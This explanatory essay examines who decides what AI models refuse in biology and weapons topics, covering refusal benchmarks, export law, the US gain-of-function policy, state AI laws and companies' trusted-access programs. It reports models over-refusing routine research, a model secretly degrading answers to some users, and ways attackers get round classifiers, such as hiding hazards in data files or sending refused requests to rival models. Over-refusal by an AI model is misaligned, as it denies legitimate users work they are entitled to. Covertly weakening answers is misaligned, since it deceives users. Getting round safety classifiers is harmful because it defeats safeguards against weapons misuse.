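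The refusal rate was higher for routine work partly because of how the specialists wrote the tasks. They kept obvious warning words out of the hazard tasks, while the routine tasks were generally full of words such as "pathogen". Any filter that goes by wording would do badly on this test. The result is good evidence that a careful attacker can hide a hazard in a data file, but much weaker evidence about ordinary use, where some people with bad intentions will ask openly for what they want.

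Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task should go ahead, instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok models then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazard tasks, up from 13%. The researchers take this as an early sign that letting a model reason about the biology could work better than screening for words. However, GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks also rose, from 4% to 20%. Perhaps telling a model to look for threats makes it more likely to refuse any task.

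The people behind the benchmark had been hindered by refusals themselves. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, one of the senior researchers, describes his daily experience using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". The team released only two example tasks to the public and restricted access to the rest, so most readers can't judge how routine the tasks described as routine are.

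### Three classes of question

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 prompts into three classes, each with its own rule about who should get an answer. The prompts are single questions with no files or tools. The paper comes from SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological catastrophes.

| Class | Prompts | Examples | Who should get an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
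| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens; evading the screening of DNA orders | Only vetted researchers testing the safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Detailed virus engineering methods; growing a virus through repeated rounds of culture | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology; basic or well-known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

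Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. SecureBio developed the classes with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two grant-makers and several AI companies contributed funding but, according to the paper, had no say in the classes or the prompts. The named partners include no government agency, although SecureBio tagged prompts involving officially regulated pathogens. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that classifying prompts near a boundary takes subjective judgment.

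They gave each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers, posing as a member of the public, so a model was supposed to refuse the first two classes. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of those prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 73.4%, and three models from the French company Mistral refused about 10% each. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%, because the company reserves its strongest safeguards for its most capable models. If a weak model can't help an attacker much, letting it answer more freely is reasonable, but doing so lowers its score.

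Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and most of the harmless questions it refused were close to a dangerous subject. The strictest models therefore refuse some harmless questions, but developers of less strict models may be able to refuse more dangerous prompts without refusing more harmless ones. When the team retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of the prompts it was supposed to refuse, up from 45.5%, and answered almost as many harmless ones as before. Over the same period, the refusal rate for dangerous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68% for Grok 4.20, so any ranking of these models can go out of date within weeks.

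Differences in what developers' models refuse also limit what any one company's filter can achieve. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models were supposed to refuse, so someone Claude refuses can ask DeepSeek instead. But the scoring counts any substantive answer, even a wrong one. A less capable model might give an attacker bad advice, and Anthropic justifies strict safeguards on Fable by arguing that Fable offers help other models can't.

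Even good advice may not be enough for someone to succeed in a laboratory. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related lab work. But many participants in both groups failed to complete the procedures, which made a difference harder to detect, and the best models are now considerably more capable.

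### Errors and disagreements

The two benchmarks give very different impressions of the same models. Opus 4.8 was near the top of SecureBio's ranking, refusing 94.9% of the restricted prompts, while Wintermute and colleagues found that Opus models refused more legitimate research than any others. Both findings can be right, because each team used its own definition of what a model should refuse.

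The two lists could differ on the virologist's plan to grow wild bird flu samples in mammalian cells. SecureBio classes detailed advice on growing viruses this way as dual-use, so a model that helped her without verifying who she was would lose marks. If Wintermute and colleagues had adapted the same experiment from a published paper, a model that declined to help would count as refusing routine research. They think a model that refuses their routine tasks is applying a stricter standard than scientific journals do, though they don't claim the tasks are perfectly safe.

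*RefusalBench* (2026) uses another definition of danger. Its prompts come in matched sets of three that describe the same kind of task but change the biological target and its regulatory risk classification, from a harmless human protein to one linked to a pathogen. This is a good way to test whether a model is reacting to the target. But like a named list, it makes danger depend mainly on what the scientist is studying, and much less on what she plans to do with it.

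Some of the failures are errors by almost any definition. Rewriting the salmon software in a new programming language threatens nobody, and an agent that helps to produce a hidden toxin has missed a real hazard. Other results are harder to interpret. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one topic in SecureBio's most dangerous class, and that topic accounted for more than two-fifths of the restricted prompts that the four strictest Claude models answered.

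Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot, and the ten developers may have overlooked the same danger. They may instead have considered the topic and judged the information too harmless or too widely available to block. The paper doesn't name the topic, for safety reasons, so readers can't judge which explanation is more plausible.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a newer model's score on SecureBio's test and accurately describes the test as a measure of refusal "under a specified policy for general users". A score of 95% means that a model closely follows SecureBio's policy. Whether this makes the public safer depends on whether the policy is right.

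Marshall and colleagues want developers to adopt a shared definition of dangerous biology as a minimum standard, so that attackers can't get from one company's model what another's refuses. They recognise that a uniform standard could also make every company miss the same dangers. Wintermute and colleagues doubt that a benchmark can prescribe one correct pattern of refusals, because the acceptable level of risk "is not fixed by nature" and should differ between a public chatbot and a service for verified scientists. Better classifiers could prevent a block like Patro's, but they wouldn't settle whether an anonymous user should get help with growing bird flu in mammalian cells.

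## Where the authority behind each list comes from

Somebody has to decide whether an anonymous user gets help with growing bird flu in mammalian cells. The power to make decisions like this comes from five sources:

- A statute: Congress gave the executive branch power over exports, and the resulting list binds everyone in the United States.
- Public money: the biology policy binds scientists and universities that accept federal research funds.
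- Ownership and contract: an AI company owns its model and sets the terms on which customers use it.
- Expertise: specialists describe what is dangerous, and others choose to adopt the description, as several research teams did with the WMDP benchmark.
- A law that requires an AI company to have a safety framework but leaves much of the content to the company.

The virologist can avoid some of these more easily than others. She can switch to another company's model in a minute. She could try to work without federal money, though few academics in her field manage it. Export law applies to her whether or not she has agreed to it.

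### The Commerce Department and its partners

Of the lists discussed here, the export control list has the clearest basis in statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the President to control exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The Secretary of Commerce keeps the list, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. An earlier statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers for the 17 years before the 2018 Act.

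Congress left officials to decide the individual entries. For pathogens, an entry usually starts at the Australia Group, which adds an agent only if all its members agree. The Commerce Department then clears a rule with the other departments and publishes it. The nerve toxin neosaxitoxin got onto the American list this way. Technical advisory committees, drawn largely from industry, advise the department on questions such as where to set a numerical limit.

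Because these groups work by consensus, any member can block a change. This is more of a problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia, than in the Australia Group, which doesn't. The United States can also add items alone, as it did with the Siberian tick-borne virus.

When export law stops a scientist from sharing a protocol, the authority comes from Congress and passes through several departments, and often through a meeting of foreign governments. The Atomic Energy Act gave officials much less discretion, because Congress itself defined what information was restricted and let the agency only remove information from that definition. Congress also exempted most export rulemaking from the usual public comment and court review. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, and it agreed to lift the controls by July 1 (Kelley and DiMolfetta,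 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

### The White House science office

In biology, the President set the definition. Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), defined dangerous gain-of-function research and listed seven outcomes. It gave the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to write a new policy, in coordination with the national security adviser and the heads of the relevant agencies. The policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

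The science office kept the order's seven outcomes but widened the definition of dangerous research. The order covered research that could have significant consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" one of the outcomes. The office's policy added research with a "substantial risk" of achieving one. It also extended the sixth outcome, greater susceptibility to an agent, to cover animals and plants as well as people, and created a category of "potential" dangerous research.

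The virologist plans to grow wild bird flu samples in mammalian cells. She isn't trying to change the viruses, so under the order's wording her experiment would probably count only if one actually adapted. Under the policy, the risk of adaptation can be enough, so whether she gets her grant could depend on a phrase that White House staff added.

The policy has no list of agents, so the closest equivalent to a list entry is a decision about a particular project. The funding agency makes that decision after the central review body makes its recommendation. That body must include officials and experts in fields ranging from molecular biology to law enforcement and ethics, and intelligence agencies can contribute information. The White House also keeps control of how agencies apply the policy, because the Executive Office of the President gives final clearance to their implementation plans.

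The policy's authority comes from the terms of grants and contracts. The order lets agencies treat a grant recipient's violation as a violation by the recipient's employer, which gives universities their own reason to monitor their scientists. The order also calls for recipients to certify that they don't take part in or fund certain risky research abroad.

This kind of authority is fairly easy to defend when it covers only work the government pays for. Nobody has a right to a federal grant, and a scientist who dislikes the conditions can turn the money down. It is harder to defend when a grant for one project creates duties for another. For example, a university that takes federal life sciences money must report dangerous research funded by a private foundation.

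Both the order and the policy cite a provision of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, so the science office has some basis in statute for acting. But the U.S. government concedes in the policy's first footnote that it needs "additional statutory action" to stop all such research in the country. An interagency group will look into ways to cover private work. The 2025 order had already called for a legislative proposal within 180 days to fill any gaps in the government's powers.

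### Executives and boards

An AI company doesn't need a statute to refuse a question. It owns the model, and customers accept its terms when they sign up.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that is separate from the shareholders and appoints some of the company's directors, but it doesn't need the trust's approval. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and has had to approve the reviewers.

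The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, helps write the policy, makes "judgment calls" on what it means, and approves decisions to develop or release models under it. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer.

The board has to approve the policy and its thresholds, but not the classifier constitution, which staff rewrote in the summer of 2026 after consulting experts. A biologist would notice a change to the constitution much sooner than a change to a threshold.

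OpenAI involves more people in the drafting. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews risks, can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as can executives including the heads of preparedness, security, compliance and legal affairs. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the framework needs. Material updates then go "for oversight" to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which is responsible for complying with the EU's rules. The framework doesn't require either body to vote for a change before it takes effect, so Anthropic's board has a more definite formal role.

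In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They wrote before the trust gained its say over outside reviewers, but the objection mostly stands, because reviewers can criticise the company's reasoning but cannot change its policy.

Anthropic doesn't think companies should make the final decision either. In its policy, it recommends that third parties determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests national regulation as one way to do this, with standards bodies and auditors taking on the role for now.

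### Laws that leave the thresholds to companies

Governments have started to regulate these frameworks, but they have left companies a good deal of discretion. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. The group published its final report in June 2025, and SB 53 was written to implement the recommendations. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes SB 53's approach as "very light-touch". An analysis from the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

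Late amendments made the bill less demanding. According to another analysis from the California Legislature, they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers through regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will make recommendations each year, and the legislature will decide.

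The final text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk by its result. A frontier model must materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
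- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- by evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind. For example, if an AI model repeats what Fouchier's ferret paper already explains, the answer alone can't create a catastrophic risk under the law. Export law has a comparable exclusion for published information, but Anthropic's biology classifier has no obvious equivalent.

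A plan that the model assembles from a dozen papers is different, because nobody has published anything similar. The Californian wording therefore partly answers the question about synthesis that the *Progressive* case left open. Someone would still have to decide how close a published source must be to count as similar.

California law defines catastrophic risk, but each large developer sets its own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose one. The developer must write and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including those thresholds. The law doesn't say which questions a model must refuse. The developer must follow its own framework and faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

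This arrangement makes promises enforceable, which is an improvement over a voluntary policy. But it can also encourage companies to be vague, because a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards will seldom be clearly in breach, while one that commits to a precise test may be.

The largest developers keep more than one document. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and has separate compliance frameworks to address the definitions in laws such as SB 53. OpenAI uses its older *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond the law. Each company's most ambitious statements may therefore be in the document that is harder for a state to enforce.

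### New York and the European Union

New York adopted nearly the same law through a different process. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment passed the second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed and replaced the original article.

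The amended RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk as SB 53 does and requires an identical framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

Unlike California, New York created an office, within its Department of Financial Services, with broad power to make rules under the law, including further reporting and publication requirements. In November 2026 the office opened registration for large developers, and the Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the law from January, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office could require companies to explain their thresholds in more detail, but it is less clear that it could set the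 thresholds itself.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which roughly means a large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act gives no casualty figure. Independent experts then drafted a Code of Practice for the European Commission, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. The code names four risks for signatories to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

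| | What counts as a severe risk | Who drafted it | What the company decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways | Legislators, following an expert report and working with advocacy groups | Its thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Legislators, then the governor's office and legislators together | The same, subject to any further state rules |
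| EU, AI Act and code | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, with four named risks | EU institutions wrote the Act; independent experts drafted the code | Its risk tiers and how much remaining risk to accept, which it must justify |

OpenAI's framework shows how much discretion these laws leave companies. It covers the code's four risks but has no tiers for manipulation. Its upper two tiers for weapons are nearly the same as definitions OpenAI wrote before SB 53 became law. The framework gives more than 50 deaths as an example of severe harm, while California's figure also includes serious injuries.

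Companies and lawmakers have influenced each other. Williams and Freund note that 11 other companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023, and that these served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, describing such frameworks as an established industry practice. Lawmakers had good reason to start with the companies' frameworks, since the companies knew more about their models than anyone else did. But as a result, companies first chose what a framework should look like and now write the contents of the frameworks the law requires.

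### A government definition inside a company's filter

Experts' recommendations rarely take effect until someone with another kind of authority adopts them. The seven outcomes in the biology policy, for example, closely follow seven kinds of experiment that a federal advisory board of scientists had singled out years earlier. The board's list could affect a scientist's funding only after the government put it in a policy.

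The government has expertise on nuclear weapons that an AI company can't legally get anywhere else. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it.

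Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier, which it announced in 2025. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, the company generated more than 300 artificial prompts to test it, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The artificial prompts let Anthropic avoid showing the government its users' conversations, and the agency did not have to share its classified information.

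The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have nearly an even chance of flagging none of those 80. With real users, whose conversations are almost all harmless, even a 1% error rate would produce mostly false alarms.

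The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. It flagged conversations about nuclear weapons set off by news from the Middle East. A second system that summarises several flagged conversations together classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. The company concluded that the classifier worked well but gave no error rates for real traffic.

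Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the project "security theater". She argues that a model that never had access to nuclear secrets can't reveal them, according to the AI Now Institute's summary of *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025). Her objection is strong if the classifier is meant to guard classified facts, but weaker if the danger lies in helping someone combine public facts, as the government argued in the *Progressive* case. Outsiders can't tell which danger the classifier is meant to address, because Anthropic published the test scores but not the indicators.

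Anthropic offered to share its approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but each company can choose whether to use it. The NNSA, a government agency, wrote the definition of danger but never issued it as a rule or took on the power to enforce it. Anthropic therefore decides what happens when the classifier flags a conversation, such as one in which a student asks about reactor physics.

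## What is published and what can be appealed

People can't follow or challenge a rule unless they know roughly what it is. But a precise public list of hazardous knowledge can help an attacker by showing which methods experts fear most. A list of the exact questions an AI company blocks would be worse, since it would also reveal which questions the company doesn't block.

The keeper of a list doesn't have to publish all of it or none of it, because a restriction has four layers:

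- the category, such as virology
- the reasons for restricting it
- the exact boundary between what is restricted and what is allowed
- the individual decision about a particular export, experiment or question

An attacker learns most from the exact boundary between what is allowed and what is restricted, and very little from the category, since anyone could guess that a company restricts virology. The company can disclose an individual decision to the person affected without publishing it, though someone who collects enough decisions can start to work out the boundary.

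| Layer | Export control | Biology policy | AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category | Public | Public | Public, in broad terms |
| Reasons | Public, often brief | Public, in general terms | Public at length for the model, with some redactions |
| Exact boundary | Mostly public | Left to reviewers' judgment | Private |
| Individual decision | The applicant learns it; the public usually doesn't | The applicant learns it; the review body reports each year on its recommendations | The user normally sees a notice |

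### Export lists and the courts

The Commerce Department publishes a detailed list of what it controls because exporters have to apply the rules themselves. This is fairly safe because the list names items without explaining how to make them, and any microbiologist already knows, for example, that yellow fever virus is dangerous.

An exporter who is still unsure can file a classification request, describing the item or technology and asking the Bureau of Industry and Security which entry covers it. The virologist's colleague could ask about the plan assembled from a dozen published papers. By law, the bureau normally keeps such requests confidential. This protects trade secrets, but the next scientist with the same question can't look up the answer.

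If the bureau intends to refuse a licence, it must explain why and give the applicant 20 days to respond. The applicant can appeal a refusal to the under secretary who heads the bureau, and the under secretary's decision is final. As with nuclear secrets, an official of the department that made the original decision also makes the final decision on appeal.

Export control decisions are hard to challenge in court. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, part of the Export Control Reform Act, exempts export control from the usual rules that require agencies to invite comments on a proposed regulation before adopting it, and from those that let people ask a court to overturn an agency's decision, for instance because it was arbitrary. Someone facing a civil penalty still gets a formal hearing, but someone refused a licence does not. The President must explain any proposed change to the regulations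 to one committee in each house of Congress.

A reasonable argument for skipping public comment is that foreign buyers could stock up while officials read the submissions. The earlier export statute had a similar exemption, but in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* Congress added that it wanted "meaningful opportunity for public comment" where practicable. The section that replaced it has no such sentence, though the 2018 Act does require a comment period when officials identify "emerging and foundational" technologies for control.

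The bureau often invites comments anyway, but it can choose when to consider them. In 2025 it issued a rule extending restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates, then suspended it for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 2027. The bureau cited the exemption and said it had not considered the comments on the original rule, which it would save for later rulemaking. This delay mattered little, but the bureau could use the same power to add a restriction.

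### Bernstein, Junger and encryption code

The exemption does not override the Constitution. Two disputes over encryption software in the 1990s tested how far the Constitution protects someone who wants to publish controlled information.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department, which then controlled encryption as a munition, told him he needed a licence for both. He sued in 1995, and officials conceded that he could publish the paper without one, but not the code.

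In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so a licence requirement restrained speech before publication. The Constitution allows such a system only with strict safeguards, but this one gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for some decisions and offered no meaningful review by a court. The lack of court review protects the government in an ordinary licensing dispute, but here it was one of the reasons the government lost.

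The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and Bernstein's case, like the hydrogen bomb case, ended without a binding answer.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. He filed classification requests in 1997, and the Commerce Department replied that four of his five programs needed a licence. A printed textbook chapter containing encryption code did not need one, but an electronic copy might. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider the relaxed rules, without deciding whether the licence requirement was valid.

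The courts therefore left open how far the government may restrict code. A written laboratory plan is closer to ordinary speech than code is, so a scientist denied a licence to publish such a plan would have a serious constitutional argument. But that argument would not help a user whose request an AI company refuses, because the First Amendment limits governments, not private companies.

### If the virologist's grant is refused

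The biology policy lets a scientist make her case before the decision, because she helps write the risk assessment that reviewers read. The review procedure ends with the funding agency's decision.

The general rules on federal grants mostly protect people who already have grants. An agency that ends a grant because the recipient broke its conditions must give the recipient a chance to object. An applicant to the NIH can also dispute flaws in the scientific review of her proposal, but that review is separate from the question of whether her experiment is too dangerous. The virologist would therefore have more protection if the government took away an existing grant than if it refused her a new one. Export law similarly gives more protection against penalties than against refusals.

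The central review body's annual public reports would improve on earlier practice. In 2018 the health department privately approved new bird flu experiments by Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the public found out the next year from a news story in *Science*.

If the reports gave only totals, the virologist could not learn from them whether growing wild bird flu in mammalian cells counts as dangerous. She could learn this from a full description of each refused experiment, but everyone else could then see which experiments a panel of experts expected to work. The body could safely say more about the projects it cleared, and these would be more useful examples for most applicants, who want to know whether ordinary work is allowed.

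### Published thresholds and private filters

AI companies publish much more about how dangerous their models might be than about what their filters block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, is 319 pages long. In it, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic still gave Fable the new biology classifiers.

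A user who had read only the threshold would not have expected that, but the reasons are more informative. Anthropic thought the model could already raise an expert team's chances of developing a new weapon. Some of its evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, planned how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general biologist produced better plans than all three teams with a plant disease specialist. The sample was small, but the result was worrying because the threshold was about replacing rare specialists.

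Anthropic redacts some sensitive material from its Risk Reports and notes each redaction. California's SB 53 has a similar requirement for the safety documents that large developers must publish. A developer may remove text to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons, but must describe what kind of text it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something was removed, and a regulator may be able to find out what it was.

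Anthropic presumably keeps its classifier constitution private because an attacker could use the text to work out how to disguise a harmful request so that it gets past the classifier. A company could publish only the descriptions of harmless uses, so that a biologist could check whether the classifier is supposed to allow her work. Even these descriptions would help an attacker somewhat, because he could copy their wording.

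But he can learn a good deal without the text by sending questions and seeing which ones the classifier blocks. Anthropic found one group that had done roughly this. The group ran a service that passed researchers' questions to Claude, and it built a system to send the ones Claude would refuse to a rival company's model. Secrecy probably does more to stop casual attackers than organised ones. An honest biologist who doesn't want to look suspicious may never test what the classifier blocks.

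### The restriction that Fable's users couldn't see

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, users saw a notice if their biology question was blocked, but those who asked for help developing advanced language models might get a deliberately worse answer without being told.

The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the system card's original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage covered requests for help with tasks such as building the systems that train a large model or designing AI chips. Fable would still answer these itself, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

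The system card had disclosed the category and the reasons. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards, and its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic hid only the individual decisions. There is a practical case for hiding them, because a rival who sees a refusal can rephrase the request, while one who gets a mediocre answer may give up.

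Secretly weakening answers harms honest users much more than visibly blocking them. A researcher who gets a bad answer without a warning may build on it, or conclude that her own idea doesn't work. She can't complain about a decision she doesn't know anyone made. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) felt that a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't. Because users couldn't tell which answers Anthropic had weakened, the policy also gave people outside the affected 0.03% a reason to distrust Fable's answers.

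Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It also rewrote the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections on June 11.

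The restriction stayed, and a spokesperson defended it partly on grounds of national security, saying that Claude should not help foreign adversaries catch up in AI chips and the software that runs them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, had objected to the restriction itself, so making the blocks visible did not address his objection. He argued that a company that wants to slow down self-improving AI should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it.

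Outsiders could force the change only because Anthropic had published the category, though deep in a very long document. They did it through public anger, which works best for people with a large audience, rather than through an appeal. Biologists had been complaining about blocked questions for longer, with slower results.

### Trusted access in place of an appeal

If a scientist's legitimate questions keep getting blocked, the main remedy companies offer is trusted access. They check who she is and, if she qualifies, apply a different filter to her. This is not really an appeal, because it doesn't involve reviewing whether the original decision was right. Even if she gets in, the classifier will make the same mistake with the next person who asks her question.

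A request alone often doesn't reveal its purpose, so having a human reviewer reread it might not help much. Asking about the person and her laboratory might help more, but it is less useful for a student or a patient, who has no institution to vouch for the question.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. The applicant must prove their identity and affiliation, have authority to apply for the organisation, and describe research that fits its mission. The terms also mention channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person to oversee access. The organisation must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund "in its sole discretion".

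A large university already has departments that do most of this, but a four-person laboratory with a personal subscription doesn't. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower still. It is limited to "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI acknowledges in the program's description that the standard safeguards cause some researchers a lot of difficulty. For GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, OpenAI's *Request access* tells organisations only that, if turned down, they may be eligible in future.

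Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, was invitation-only in September 2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, but scientists can now apply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which could be a problem for a laboratory with confidential results. Anthropic has said it is working with the US government on an access program for life scientists, so some of the vetting may eventually have public authority behind it.

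Computer security researchers have an easier route. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* accepts people on ordinary paid plans, including individual ones, and has three levels of access. Anyone who thinks the filter has blocked a legitimate use can also apply for an adjustment through the company's *Cyber Use Case* form, which is closer to an appeal. Anthropic may be more cautious in biology because a mistake there could be harder to undo.

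In an OpenAI forum thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, several scientists describe being shut out. One, a virologist in Taiwan, pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. The filter blocked the virologist's question about whether the acidity inside a cell changes while a virus multiplies. Without an institutional account, the virologist couldn't apply for trusted access, and the automated help service kept repeating the instructions for setting one up. Another user worried that scientists in Brazil and other countries with fewer resources would lose a tool that could have narrowed the gap. In another thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user named csernab had the impression that trusted access was available only in the United States, or was at least hard for individuals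 to get.

These are unverified complaints from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how common the problem is. But the complaint about individuals matches OpenAI's terms. The American virologist in the running example could probably get her university to apply, while the virologist in Taiwan, whose work may be equally legitimate, has no such option.

In the first thread, a doctoral student in immunology proposed that OpenAI verify individuals once a year, using a background check, proof that they work in the field, their publications and a questionnaire. This would help many people in small laboratories, though the student conceded that background checks would be harder outside the United States. Companies could also rely on existing government checks, such as the FBI's screening of people who handle select agents, but that screening covers only a small group of mostly American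 scientists.

Anthropic favours using information about institutions as well as about accounts. An institution can confirm that a person works there and that a committee has approved the project, but it is a less reliable guide to what the research is for. The Soviet biological weapons program employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so even an honest reference from a colleague would not have shown what the work was for.

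### The researchers Anthropic banned

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, an unusually detailed account of people whose access it had cut off. The report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that might support a weapons program. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before.

A researcher outside the United States was studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals, almost the same subject as the virologist's. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The plan included engineering mutations linked to airborne spread and testing them in animals. Because the classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical.

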